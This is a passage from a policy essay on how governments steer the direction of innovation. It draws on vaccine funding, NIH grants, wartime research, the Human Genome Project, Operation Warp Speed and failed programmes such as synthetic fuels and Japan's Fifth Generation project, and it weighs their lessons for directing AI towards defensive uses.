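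Finkelstein also found no clear increase in basic research, as measured by animal trials and patent applications. Companies mainly took more candidates into human trials, and more than half of the added trials were of combination vaccines, which put existing protection against several diseases into one injection. She estimated that for most of the diseases, the new products mainly took sales from old ones and brought society no net benefit. For one disease, however, the benefits of the additional research exceeded those of the extra vaccinations.

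Grants can reach the earlier stages. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of medical research. Funders favour promising fields, in which companies would have patented more anyway, so the effect of grants is hard to isolate. But the NIH funds applications in order of their scores until the budget runs out. Applications just above and just below the cut-off are about equally good, so a field with unusually many just above it gets extra money for reasons that have little to do with its promise.

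Azoulay and colleagues traced these windfalls from grants to the scientific articles they supported, and then to the company patents that cited those articles. They also counted related patents that cited no NIH work, so that the total would account for any private research that public money had displaced. An extra $10 million produced 2.7 additional private patents, or one for about every $3.7 million. Public money had therefore added to private invention. But half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the NIH had awarded the grant for, so a funder interested only in that disease would have paid roughly $7.4 million for each relevant patent.

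For a health ministry, the other half is a bonus. It is less welcome to someone trying to advance a defence without advancing an attack, because it shows that a grant's stated purpose only loosely controls how its results are used. Results were used outside that purpose even though the NIH consists largely of separate institutes for separate diseases or parts of the body.

Scientists are reluctant to change research topics. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examined how researchers responded when the NIH invited applications on particular topics. They were much more likely to apply when the topic was close to their existing work, as a summary by the American Economic Association explains, and even a small change of subject took substantial funding. An abstract of the 2018 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a change of one standard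 deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", required a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract omits this figure, but says targeted grants may still be worth the expense because they appear to attract more productive scientists.

The cheapest way to build up a field is therefore to pay people who already work in related fields. A defensive AI programme would probably get more for its money by giving security engineers models and computing time than by retraining language-model researchers as security engineers.

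### Paying for effort or for results

The NIH grants are push funding, which pays for research in advance. The vaccine policies worked as pull funding, which pays for a result, for instance through a prize or a promise to buy. A push funder chooses the researchers and bears the loss if they fail. A pull funder pays only for success and can leave the choice of method to the inventors, but has to describe the desired result in advance. Inventors have to trust that the money will still be there when they finish and finance the work themselves until then, which favours large companies. Governments can combine the two, as the United States did in Operation Warp Speed, its Covid-19 vaccine programme.

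The economist Michael Kremer argued in 2001 that a guaranteed market might work better than research subsidies for developing a specific vaccine. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation tried a version of his idea for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of fatal pneumonia in young children. They put $1.5 billion into an advance market commitment run with Gavi, the international alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries.

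Each company that joined promised to supply a set number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each. In return, it received a share of the fund equal to its share of the target of 200 million doses a year. The fund paid this money as a supplement of $3.50 a dose, so the company earned $7 on each of its early doses. GSK and Pfizer, the first to join, each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 percent of the target, which entitled each to $225 million. That covered the supplement on about 64 million doses, roughly a fifth of what each had promised over the ten years. The companies thus recovered their factory construction costs early, and poor countries had a price ceiling for the rest of the ten years.

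Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reviewed the results in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). By then more than 150 million children had received the vaccine, and they estimated that it had saved about 700,000 lives. The commitment cannot be credited with all of those lives, because Gavi would presumably have bought some pneumococcal vaccine without it. They acknowledged that they had no proper comparison. Their best substitute was the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment and took about five years longer to reach the same relative coverage in the countries Gavi supports.

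It is more doubtful that the commitment sped up invention. GSK's and Pfizer's vaccines were already in late development when donors made their pledges, and European regulators approved both in 2009. Critics such as the health-policy scholar Donald Light and Médecins Sans Frontières complained that much of the subsidy went to two rich companies for products that already existed. A cheaper vaccine from the Serum Institute of India, which qualified for the scheme only at the end of 2019, is a better candidate for an invention that the commitment induced. Kremer, Levin and Snyder described pneumococcal vaccine as a technologically close target, for which the main task was to get companies to build capacity. The commitment therefore did not test whether a promise to buy a product can lead to new science. That would require a more distant target, such as a malaria vaccine when Kremer first wrote.

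Finkelstein's results are similar. In both cases, the promise of a larger market moved nearly finished products towards patients but had little visible effect on basic research. Pull funding therefore mostly shortened two parts of the exposure window, the last part of development and the adoption lag. This may be what a funder wants for a defence that already works in the laboratory.

### Steering AI away from automation

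Economists who have applied these ideas to AI have mostly worried about jobs. In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguished automation, in which machines take over tasks that people used to do, from technologies that create new tasks for people. They argued that companies automate too much. In the worst cases, the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker, so the worker loses a job and the economy gains little. They partly blamed the tax system and the business models of a few large technology companies.

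In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of more than 25 percent, and software and equipment at about 5 percent after the tax reform of 2017. A company could therefore profit from replacing a worker with a machine that was no more productive. The government is already influencing the direction of technology in this way, apparently without meaning to. It could remove the bias without having to forecast which kinds of AI will turn out well.

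In *Steering Technological Progress*, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz asked when a government should choose the direction of innovation. If it could redistribute income at no cost, it could let inventors pursue whatever raised output most and then compensate the losers. Real redistribution is costly and incomplete, so it can be better to favour inventions that raise the demand for labour. They argued that the most desirable inventions make workers more productive without replacing them, help people on low incomes, and apply to goods that take a lot of labour to produce. They considered measures ranging from persuading entrepreneurs, to changing tax, labour and patent law, to directly subsidising or taxing innovation.

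Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson turned this into a set of policy proposals in *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023). They proposed taxing employment and purchases of equipment or algorithms at similar rates, and spending public research money on tools that complement workers. They also wanted AI experts inside government to advise on whether tools sold as helping teachers or nurses really did so, before publicly funded schools and clinics adopted them. Since governments pay for so much education and health care, their purchasing is a form of pull funding.

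Governments can also slow automation instead of trying to redirect it. Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation* (2025) models workers who lose their jobs to machines, need time to find new ones and cannot borrow enough to live on while they look. In the model, companies ignore this hardship when they decide how fast to automate, so taxing automation to slow it down can make the economy more efficient, even if the government does not care about inequality. Officials would have to identify automation to tax it, but they would not have to predict which inventions will eventually create good jobs.

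The case for steering is weakest where it depends on guessing in advance whether a technology will replace workers or help them. In *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023), Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb pointed out that a tool which automates one person's skill can create work for many others. London's taxi drivers used to spend years memorising the streets. Satellite navigation automated that skill and made it less valuable, but it also allowed far more people to drive for a living. An official asked to classify navigation software in advance could have defended either answer. The paper concluded that policy should attend to the outcomes of AI, not to whether researchers set out to imitate human abilities.

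The same difficulty affects protective research. Soviet censors, for example, saw no military value in Ufimtsev's equations. Judging research by its outcomes avoids this guesswork but means acting later, when Collingridge would expect the technology to be harder to change.

### What carries over to AI

The studies of cars, vaccines and NIH grants could measure the direction of research because the research was already classified. Patent offices assign inventions to classes, vaccine trials name a disease, and NIH grants come from an institute with a particular mission. The results could still depend on the classification. When Aghion and colleagues moved hybrid cars from the clean group to an intermediate one, the estimated effect of fuel prices on clean patents fell by a third and was no longer statistically significant. A general-purpose AI model doesn't fit any such class, since the same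 training run may improve medical advice, tutoring and the ability to break into computers. If defensive models earned a subsidy, companies would have an incentive to call their next model defensive.

Taxes run into a related problem, which is that nobody has a unit for measuring the danger of an AI model. A fuel tax works without any forecast about technology because each litre of petrol releases a known amount of carbon, and manufacturers can find the cheapest way to use less of it. A government could tax computing power, which it can measure, but vaccine design uses computing power too, so the tax would slow AI down in general without changing the order in which its uses arrive.

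The car and vaccine studies also describe responses that took years. Extra vaccine trials began after about one year and extra approvals came after seven or more, while the time horizons METR measures for AI models now double every few months. A subsidy that gradually draws scientists into a field may therefore produce results only after AI models have changed a great deal. Displacement could also be worse in AI. Finkelstein thought it unlikely for vaccines because trials mainly needed money and volunteers, which drug companies could get. Skilled AI researchers and advanced chips are harder to get, so a government that pays for more of them in one field may take them from another.

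The lessons carry over best where AI leads to a product that a buyer can identify and check. A health agency can promise to buy a vaccine that passes its trials, however much AI contributed to the design, and a government can pay for each repair that a hospital has installed and tested. Nobody has to decide whether the underlying model is beneficial or dangerous to write such contracts, but the contracts do not make the model less useful to an attacker.

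## Mission-oriented innovation policy and programmes that reached their goals

In mission-oriented innovation policy, a government sets a concrete goal with a deadline, then organises research, purchasing and rules around it. This is broader than a contract to buy vaccines or software repairs, which pays for one product. The best-known case is the Apollo programme, which met President Kennedy's 1961 goal of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home before the decade ended. Such programmes are directly relevant to the second premise, that policy can change the order in which technologies arrive at an acceptable cost.

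### Missions, grants and support for an industry

A mission starts with a problem and involves whichever industries can help solve it. The Moon landing needed new textiles and new food as well as rockets, as the economist Mariana Mazzucato points out in *Mission-oriented innovation policies* (2018). General research funding, by contrast, has no end point. The NIH exists to learn how living systems work and to use that knowledge to improve health, which is work that can never be finished. Support for a single industry, such as a tax break for steelmakers, aims to help the companies in it succeed.

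In Mariana Mazzucato's version, a government chooses a goal that the public cares about, makes it measurable, sets a deadline and leaves open how to reach it. It funds a portfolio of projects and expects some to fail. One of her examples is a mission to cut the plastic entering the oceans by 90 percent within about five to ten years, and to collect more than half of the plastic already there. Chemists might develop new packaging while other teams built floating collection stations, and the mission could continue if either failed. *Innovation and Industrial strategy*, a page on her website, adds public purchasing to the tools, so that governments create demand for the results as well as paying for research. She would rather reward any company willing to work on the problem than protect a chosen industry, because industries lobby for tax breaks that lead to little new investment.

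In 1987 the economist Henry Ergas defined mission-oriented policies more narrowly, as seeking "radical innovations needed to achieve clearly set out goals of national importance" (quoted by the OECD). He contrasted them with diffusion-oriented policies, which spread technical ability through industry so that many companies can make small improvements. A mission in Ergas's sense might pay for an AI system that finds flaws in hospital software, while a diffusion policy would train hospital staff to install the repairs. The mission would produce a working defence sooner and the diffusion policy would shorten the adoption lag, whereas Mazzucato's missions are supposed to do both.

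### The wartime research office

In June 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush proposed to President Franklin Roosevelt that civilian scientists work on military problems. The United States was not yet at war, but Bush and his colleagues feared that its forces would enter the war with outdated weapons. Roosevelt approved a committee to organise the work, and a year later he expanded it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how OSRD's scientists met military officers to find out what the forces needed, then hired universities and companies to do the research. This was radical at a time when the federal government paid for very little outside research except in agriculture.

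OSRD valued speed over cost. Reviewers could assess a project within a week, and researchers usually began on a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. Contracts specified the problem and a date for the final report but left the method to the researchers. They ran for short periods, such as six months, and OSRD extended them if the work was going well. Several companies refused to sign while the government insisted on deciding who would own their inventions. OSRD then offered them first rights to the patents in return for a free licence for military use.

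By 1946 OSRD had spent more than $536 million (over $9 billion in 2022 prices) through over 2,500 contracts. It paid for major advances in radar and for the proximity fuze, which makes a shell explode near its target. It also helped bring penicillin into mass production, and it ran the early research on the atomic bomb until the army took over in 1943.

OSRD's malaria programme helped soldiers during the war more by testing an existing drug than by discovering a new one. Japan's capture of Java in 1942 cut off nearly all of the American supply of quinine, the standard treatment. OSRD supported research on more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. This research produced chloroquine, which transformed malaria treatment after the war but came too late for the fighting. The troops relied instead on atabrine, a German drug sold before the war, though they disliked its side effects.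 After researchers established in 1943 that atabrine was safe and effective, General Douglas MacArthur more or less ordered his men to take it, and malaria fell sharply by 1944.

Some of OSRD's results would have come without it. British scientists had already invented the cavity magnetron, which the American radar programme depended on, and they brought it to the United States in 1940. Penicillin was also a British discovery. OSRD's main contribution was probably to turn such discoveries into reliable equipment and medicine years sooner, and in far larger quantities. By October 1941, its projects already involved 78 percent of leading American physicists, who might otherwise have done other work. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, count such disruption to other work among the main trade-offs of any crisis programme.

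*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023), which uses data on all the inventions that OSRD funded, found that the wartime spending set off technology clusters across the country, with more high-tech businesses and jobs. The effects lasted until at least the 1970s, apparently because inventors and companies benefit from being near one another. OSRD deliberately chose institutions that were already strong, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology alone received 23 percent of its research money, so some of these places might have prospered anyway. Still, the finding is good evidence of path dependence, since about five years of urgent spending influenced where Americans invented things for decades.

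### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and aimed to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA within 15 years, for about $3 billion. The NIH and the US Department of Energy led it, with major support from the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. The organisers divided the genome among laboratories in six countries and set interim targets, such as maps of the chromosomes and the genomes of simpler organisms. They also paid for faster ways to read DNA, because the methods of 1990 worked but were far too slow and expensive. In 1996 the main laboratories agreed to publish new stretches of sequence within 24 hours.

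Two years later Craig Venter, a former NIH scientist, helped found Celera, a company that planned to sequence the genome in three years for about a tenth of the public budget. Celera broke the whole genome into random fragments and reassembled them by computer, whereas the public laboratories first mapped larger pieces, then sequenced each one. Celera could also use the public data while keeping its own behind a paywall. The public laboratories responded by speeding up and aiming for a rough draft first. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000, and the public project declared its sequence finished in April 2003, two years early and slightly under budget.

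Celera gives an unusually clear idea of what would have happened without a public project. The company would have had to manage without the public data, but scientists would probably still have had a human genome sequence within a few years. They would have had to pay for it, though. Celera charged for its data and required companies to negotiate a licence before selling products based on it. These restrictions ended for each gene when the public project sequenced it too, which took two years at most. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that were free from the start, and found that the restrictions had reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 percent. Celera's genes might simply have been less interesting to researchers, but Williams also followed the same genes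 over time and found that research on them increased once they became free.

IFP calls the project a case of selective acceleration, in which the government created a public resource that helped prevent broad patents on raw DNA sequences. Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012), in *Public R&D and social challenges*, also credit the project's funders with keeping the knowledge open to a wide range of companies. But one of those funders, the NIH, applied for patents on thousands of gene fragments in the early 1990s, before giving up the attempt in 1994.

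The Human Genome Project's goal was to sequence the human genome, which is easier than improving health. When President Clinton announced the draft sequence in 2000, he predicted it would revolutionise the treatment of most diseases. Many of the medical benefits took much longer than the sequence, because each needed its own research, trials and adoption.

### Operation Warp Speed

The United States launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to develop, make and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. By late that year its budget was about $18 billion, roughly double what OSRD spent on all its wartime research, adjusted for inflation. Officials backed six vaccines, two on each of three platforms (underlying methods of making a vaccine). One platform used messenger RNA (mRNA), genetic instructions that make the body's cells produce a harmless piece of the virus. No regulator had approved an mRNA vaccine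 for general use, so relying on that platform alone would have been risky.

A simple calculation shows why variety mattered. Suppose each platform had a 50 percent chance of working, and each vaccine on a working platform had a 70 percent chance of success. Six vaccines on a single platform would then have about a 50 percent chance of producing at least one success, because they would all fail if the platform failed. Two vaccines on each of three independent platforms would raise that chance to about 84 percent.

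The government also paid companies to manufacture doses during trials, knowing it would have to throw them away if a vaccine failed. Part of the adoption lag therefore overlapped with development. Moderna received close to $1 billion for development and then an order worth about $1.5 billion for 100 million doses. Pfizer, working with the German company BioNTech, took no American development money, but in July 2020 the government agreed to pay it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised its vaccine.

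American regulators authorised both mRNA vaccines in December 2020, Johnson & Johnson's in 2021 and Novavax's in 2022. They never authorised the other two, one from AstraZeneca and one from Sanofi and GSK. The programme missed its original target of 300 million doses by January 2021, and manufacturers had released only about 64 million by the end of that month. That was still a large number for a disease that doctors had identified about a year earlier.

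IFP says the programme radically accelerated the first fully approved mRNA vaccine, which took nine months to develop, more than ten times faster than normal. But that vaccine came from Pfizer and BioNTech, and BioNTech had begun human trials before the programme existed, as had Moderna. Both drew on years of earlier research into mRNA and coronaviruses. Without Warp Speed, at least one vaccine would probably have arrived at about the same time. Moderna's would probably have come later, because the company had never brought a product to market and depended on public money for its large trial. There would also have been fewer doses. Gross and Sampat also criticise the programme's narrow focus. The pandemic created dozens of urgent research problems, including tests, treatments and hospital procedures, and they think an organisation like OSRD could have coordinated work on all of them.

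### What the successes had in common

Four conditions recur in these programmes: a testable result, a mature scientific base, a sponsor that is also the buyer, and the authority to act.

| Condition | Wartime research office | Human Genome Project | Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testable result | Weapons and drugs tried in the field | A sequence of known length and measurable accuracy | Large clinical trials |
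| Mature science | Yes for radar and penicillin, less so for the atomic bomb | Yes, though the methods were slow and costly | Yes, after years of mRNA and coronavirus research |
| Sponsor is the buyer | The armed forces | Partly, since the funders' own scientists were major users | The federal government bought the doses |
| Authority to act | Bush's direct access to the president, and ample money | Grants, which let funders insist on open data | Joint control by the health and defence departments, with emergency powers |

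OSRD deliberately chose projects based on mature science. Bush put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rocketry because he thought it was more likely to be ready before the war ended. James Conant, one of his senior colleagues, held that the time for basic research is before a crisis.

Buying a product does not ensure that people will use it. MacArthur could order his soldiers to comply, but the American government could not make every citizen accept a vaccine, and nearly a third of Americans never completed the initial course. The genome project mostly avoided this problem by giving its data away to scientists who already wanted it.

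Three successes cannot show that these conditions guarantee success, because failed programmes may have met them too. The conditions are more useful as a warning, since a proposed mission that lacks several of them has little in common with the programmes its supporters cite.

### Problems with many users

The economist Richard Nelson asked in *The Moon and the Ghetto*, first published in the 1970s, why a country that could land people on the Moon made so little progress against poverty, illiteracy and slums. According to Mazzucato, his answer was that politics was partly to blame, but the main reason was that science and technology alone could not solve such problems.

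Foray, Mowery and Nelson later applied similar reasoning to climate change and disease. They argued that Apollo and the Manhattan Project are poor models for most of today's problems. Each project aimed at one technical capability and ended once that was achieved, and the government both funded the work and used the result. By contrast, millions of households and companies that did not fund the research have to choose to adopt a low-carbon heating system. The system also has to compete with equipment that already works and that powerful industries support. Mowery, Nelson and Martin, in *Technology policy and global warming*, add that the first versions of a new technology are usually expensive and unreliable. Computers took decades of use and small improvements to become cheap and dependable.

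For problems of this kind, Foray and colleagues recommend steady long-term funding, competing approaches, wide publication of results, and public demonstrations that show potential users how a technology performs. Their examples of demonstrations include American and British agricultural research, in which field trials gave farmers useful information about new methods. In the United States, state governments and local research stations also had a large influence on the work, so it could suit different soils, climates and crops. Mowery and colleagues report that numerous studies found a high return on spending on this research. However, organised users can gain too much influence and steer public money towards small improvements in what they already do.

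Gross and Sampat agree that the Manhattan Project is a poor model for climate policy but think OSRD as a whole is a better one. OSRD ran dozens of projects for several armed services and for Allied governments, and sent scientists into the field to help crews use radar. They concede that its customers were military, whereas private companies and households will have to adopt most climate technology.

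### IPPR's proposal for AI

AI resembles climate technology more than the Moon landing, since millions of organisations will decide how to use it. Several writers have still proposed missions for it. Lilian Coral's *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests the genome project as a better model than nuclear weapons for directing AI towards public benefit. The analogy is attractive because the project kept its results open, but a genome has a fixed length, while work on AI has no comparable end point.

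The most developed British proposal comes from the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a progressive think tank. In *The new politics of AI*, Jung (2025) argues that governments have focused on speeding up AI and making it safe, but have neglected what it is for. Jung calls the missing approach "directionism" and sorts uses of AI into three groups.

- **Uses that existing regulators can handle.** Customer-service chatbots and AI in finance need no mission, because companies' interests are close enough to the public's or regulators already have wide powers.
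- **Uses that need a mission.** These serve a clear public goal that markets neglect. Jung's main example is preventive health care.
- **Uses that governments should slow down and try out first.** AI companions, for example, could change society greatly, but nobody yet knows what the goal should be.

Jung argues that British health AI companies concentrate on diagnosis, treatment and efficiency rather than prevention, although almost seven million people in the UK live with major illnesses, many of them preventable. An app that gives one person advice about food does little to change what shops and schools sell. Jung would set a national goal and divide it into smaller targets, such as cutting childhood obesity by 25 percent by 2035. Grants, public purchasing and access to public computing would then favour AI that helps to meet those targets. Countries without leading AI companies could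 do this too, because useful products also depend on skills, data and local knowledge. Jung accepts that better AI would not be enough without other measures, such as community health centres.

The scheme is useful for finding neglected benefits but weaker at identifying dangers, because it classifies AI by its intended use. Jung suggests that coding assistants may need no additional policy, yet training in coding probably helped make Claude Mythos Preview so good at breaking into software. A use may therefore need steering because of the abilities that come with it, even if its benefits don't require any.

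### Better health and secure software as missions

"Better health" meets the four conditions poorly. Governments can measure healthy life expectancy, but it changes slowly and for many reasons, so it would be a poor measure of whether an AI programme had worked. One of Jung's example missions is to raise it by ten years by 2035, which would mean gaining about a year every year, although Jung notes that progress has stalled since about 2000. That target is hard to reconcile with Mazzucato's rule that a mission should be feasible in the time allowed.

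Researchers also know much more about the causes of many preventable diseases than about how to change the way people eat and live. Jung admits that preventive AI has yet to find reliable business models. The National Health Service could both sponsor and buy a screening tool, but nobody buys a healthier food supply on behalf of a whole country. A health minister also lacks authority over food companies, employers and schools, so Jung wants the prime minister or other senior ministers to lead each mission. A narrower goal, such as an AI-designed tuberculosis vaccine that passes its trials by a set date, would be much more like the programmes that succeeded.

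"Secure software" does somewhat better, depending on how a government defines it. Failing to break into a large program doesn't show that it is secure. Formal verification is a stricter test because it uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what its specification requires. In 2025 IFP judged that verifying all the software in critical infrastructure would be extremely expensive, but that rapid progress in AI could suddenly make it affordable. It advised governments to track the cost in the meantime and to fix the slow purchasing rules that would delay new software. In a way this follows Conant's advice, because it leaves the large effort until the science is ready.

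Governments buy software for their own departments and can order those departments to install it, much as MacArthur could order his troops to take atabrine. They have far less control over private companies, and less still over volunteers abroad who maintain widely used free software. A government could therefore run a credible mission to verify the software in its own tax, benefit and hospital systems by a set date. A mission to secure the whole internet would face the same problem as Mazzucato's plastic-free ocean, which has a measurable target but depends on many people whom no sponsor can command.

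A security mission would also have to depart from the advice to publish results widely. Openness made the genome more useful to everyone who wanted to work on it, but publishing a list of unpatched flaws would help attackers too. OSRD is the better guide here because it let its weapons divisions share with one another only what their work required, even though this made coordination harder.

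## Targeted programmes that failed, and why

Governments have also set bold technological goals and missed them badly. In some cases, later developments made the chosen technology obsolete. In others, the science was not ready, people could not use what they received, or the goal was so broad that it ruled almost nothing out. Most of these programmes had able defenders, some of whom were partly right.

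### Synthetic fuels and the price of oil

In 1979, after the Iranian Revolution pushed up oil prices, President Jimmy Carter proposed an $88 billion corporation to develop American alternatives. Time's *The Synthetic Fuels Corporation is mired in mismanagement* gives his target as 2.5 million barrels a day by 1990. Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 with targets of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and two million by 1992. The corporation would mainly offer loan and price guarantees to companies making liquid fuel or gas from coal and oil shale. It could commit almost $20 billion at once, with the rest to follow.

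The economist Hans Landsberg explained in *The Death of Synfuels* (1986) why the first target was unrealistic. It required ten plants that each produced 50,000 barrels a day, and nobody had built even one that size. Each would have cost about $4 billion and used about seven million tons of coal a year. In 1984 Congress's auditors reported in *Synthetic Fuels Corporation's progress in aiding synthetic fuels development* that the corporation had signed contracts for two projects, which would together produce 9,500 barrels a day, less than 2 percent of the target.

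Oil prices had begun to fall in 1982, and most of the companies withdrew. Congress cut the corporation's spending authority by nearly half in 1984 and abolished it from April 1986. Landsberg thought Congress should have asked the corporation to learn how such plants perform, instead of to produce a quantity of fuel by a certain date. He also blamed the managers, who saw themselves as investment bankers and judged applicants by their creditworthiness. But he warned that abolition could be unwise, because oil would become expensive again and the country had at least learned from its mistakes. *The US Synthetic Fuels Corporation* (Diaz Anadon and Nemet, 2013) also examined how a perceived failure affects later policy.

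The government's losses depended heavily on the form of support. Under a price guarantee, which is a kind of pull funding, the government paid only if a plant produced fuel. A shale-oil plant in Colorado had a $400 million price guarantee, but technical faults kept it from operating, so the guarantee had cost nothing by early 1986. For the Great Plains gas plant in North Dakota, the Department of Energy had instead guaranteed a $1.5 billion loan. When the owners defaulted in 1985, the department ended up running a plant that could not compete.

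Linda Cohen and Roger Noll compared synthetic fuels with five other American programmes in *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), written with Jeffrey Banks. "Pork barrel" means public spending that legislators support because it brings money to their districts. Weidenbaum's *A New Technology Policy for the United States?* quotes Cohen and Noll's verdict that "the entire synfuels program had a quality of madness to it". Weidenbaum, an economist who opposed such subsidies in general, put the waste at $3 billion.

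In *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, an interview with Anne Michaud, Cohen said that a government pays partly to find out whether something will work, so she did not count a programme as a failure merely because its product never sold. She said the government should change course if the product probably won't work, but in four of the six cases it did not. Her main example was the Clinch River reactor in Tennessee, a demonstration plant for breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they consume. By 1975 it was clear that electricity demand and uranium prices would not justify a breeder industry any time soon. The government kept trying to build the reactor for another eight years, and cut the underlying research to pay for it. Companies all over the country held subcontracts, so many members of Congress had a reason to protect the project.

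Synthetic fuels had the opposite political problem. Once oil was cheap, politicians lost interest in alternatives and funding collapsed. Political pressure can keep construction projects going too long and end research too early. Cohen suggested funding science separately from technology development, so that an over-budget demonstration project could not use up research money. This would also suit an AI programme that funds both data centres and security research, since data centres bring far more visible spending to a district than research does.

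### Japan's choice of a kind of AI

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982 to build computers with many processors working in parallel. Its engineers based the design on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. The project cost 54.15 billion yen (about $417 million) over ten years, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa 1993). The computer scientist Ehud Shapiro (1992) recalled that Japan also wanted to refute the charge that it only exploited knowledge from abroad.

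The engineers built working machines, but according to The Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project*, customers ignored them even in Japan, and the ministry had little more success giving the software away. Ordinary computers had become much faster and cheaper because manufacturers could spread the cost of improving their chips over millions of buyers, so few customers had reason to switch to special hardware and an unfamiliar way of programming. AI later advanced mainly through neural networks, which learn from data and make little use of hand-written rules.

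In Forethought's terms, this was differential paradigm development. A funder who cared about safety could easily have made the same choice, because explicit rules are easier for people to inspect than a neural network. The project's outcome fits the theory of directed technical change, since ordinary computers were already ahead and companies elsewhere kept improving them despite ten years of Japanese funding.

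The project's defenders emphasised its by-products. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven considered the original plan the project's most valuable part, because it brought leading experts together, collected knowledge from around the world and passed the results to industry. A 1992 New York Times report, summarised by Watkins, credited the project with training hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science. Ishikawa counted only about 100 young engineers on the project, so the higher estimate is plausible only if it includes many people at partner companies.

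The ministry also had trouble getting an independent assessment, because the people best qualified to judge logic programming, the project's chosen technique, had careers that depended on it. It invited foreign specialists to an evaluation workshop in 1992, where one logic programmer after another praised the project and urged officials to extend the life of its research institute. Shapiro, who worked in logic programming himself, compared the event to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare".

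### Goals that outran the science

In October 1983 the US military's research agency, DARPA, announced a plan to create "machine intelligence technology". DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) presented the programme as a way to exploit recent advances in AI, computer science and microelectronics. The ten-year programme was to cost about $1 billion. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* lists the three systems intended to win over the armed services: an automated assistant for Air Force pilots, battle-management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army.

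Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, wanted to improve computing in general and thought progress too uncertain for anyone to name the eventual applications. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes how DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, promised specific applications anyway to get funding. *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman's (2002) history of the programme, adds that Kahn had conceived it as a source of patronage for his "professional family". The official goals therefore came partly from a sales pitch and were a poor guide to what researchers knew how to do.

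The Army's vehicle fell far short of the programme's goals. Its cameras and computers were poor at interpreting what lay ahead, and in a 1987 test it crossed about 600 metres of rough ground at roughly 3 kilometres an hour. DARPA ended the project soon afterwards. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, calls the programme's results mixed and suggests that many of its goals were premature. Later events support that view. In 2004 DARPA offered a prize for a driverless vehicle that could complete a desert course, and no entrant finished. The following year five vehicles completed a course of more than 200 kilometres. The goal became achievable only after two decades of progress in computers, sensors and software, much of which DARPA did not pay for.

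In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen wondered what might have happened if the programme had supported networking instead, since Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web in the same period with almost no funding. But few people in 1983 could have predicted the Web, and because it needed so little money, a large grant might not have made it arrive much sooner.

The American War on Cancer also began with goals that exceeded scientific knowledge. In January 1971 President Richard Nixon called for the kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom and taken people to the Moon. Campaigners had spoken of a cure by 1976, the country's bicentennial. The National Cancer Act, signed that December, authorised about $1.6 billion over three years, and the National Cancer Institute's annual budget had more than tripled by 1977. The biologist Sol Spiegelman objected that an all-out effort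 was like trying to reach the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity.

He had a point, because nobody yet knew which human genes drive cancer. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues showed that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus had come from the DNA of normal cells. Ten years later, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, John Bailar and Elaine Smith reviewed the country's cancer statistics. They judged progress by the death rate from all cancers, adjusted for the ageing of the population, and concluded that the country was losing the war against cancer.

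Defenders reply that the programme paid for molecular biology that proved valuable elsewhere. One of its largest efforts was a search for viruses that cause cancer in people. The search found few, but it trained scientists to work with retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and their methods helped researchers identify HIV in 1983 and 1984. That benefit was substantial, though not all of it was due to the programme. Howard Temin and David Baltimore had found the enzyme characteristic of retroviruses in 1970, before the Act, and other funders might have paid for some of the later work.

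The cancer death rate is also lower now than it was in 1986. It peaked in 1991 and had fallen by about a third by the early 2020s. Some of the decline came from better drugs and earlier detection, but a large part came from people giving up smoking. Bailar and Smith had recommended moving research from treatment towards prevention, and the decline in smoking deaths suggests they were right that prevention offered large gains.

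### Laptops without lessons

One Laptop per Child, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, aimed to improve education in poor countries by giving each child a cheap, sturdy computer. Its founder, Nicholas Negroponte, hoped for a price of $100, but governments paid about $200. Peru bought about 900,000 laptops, more than any other country. They cost more than $200 million, according to *Peru's ambitious laptop program gets mixed grades* (Bajak, 2012). Each laptop cost nearly half of Peru's annual spending per primary pupil.

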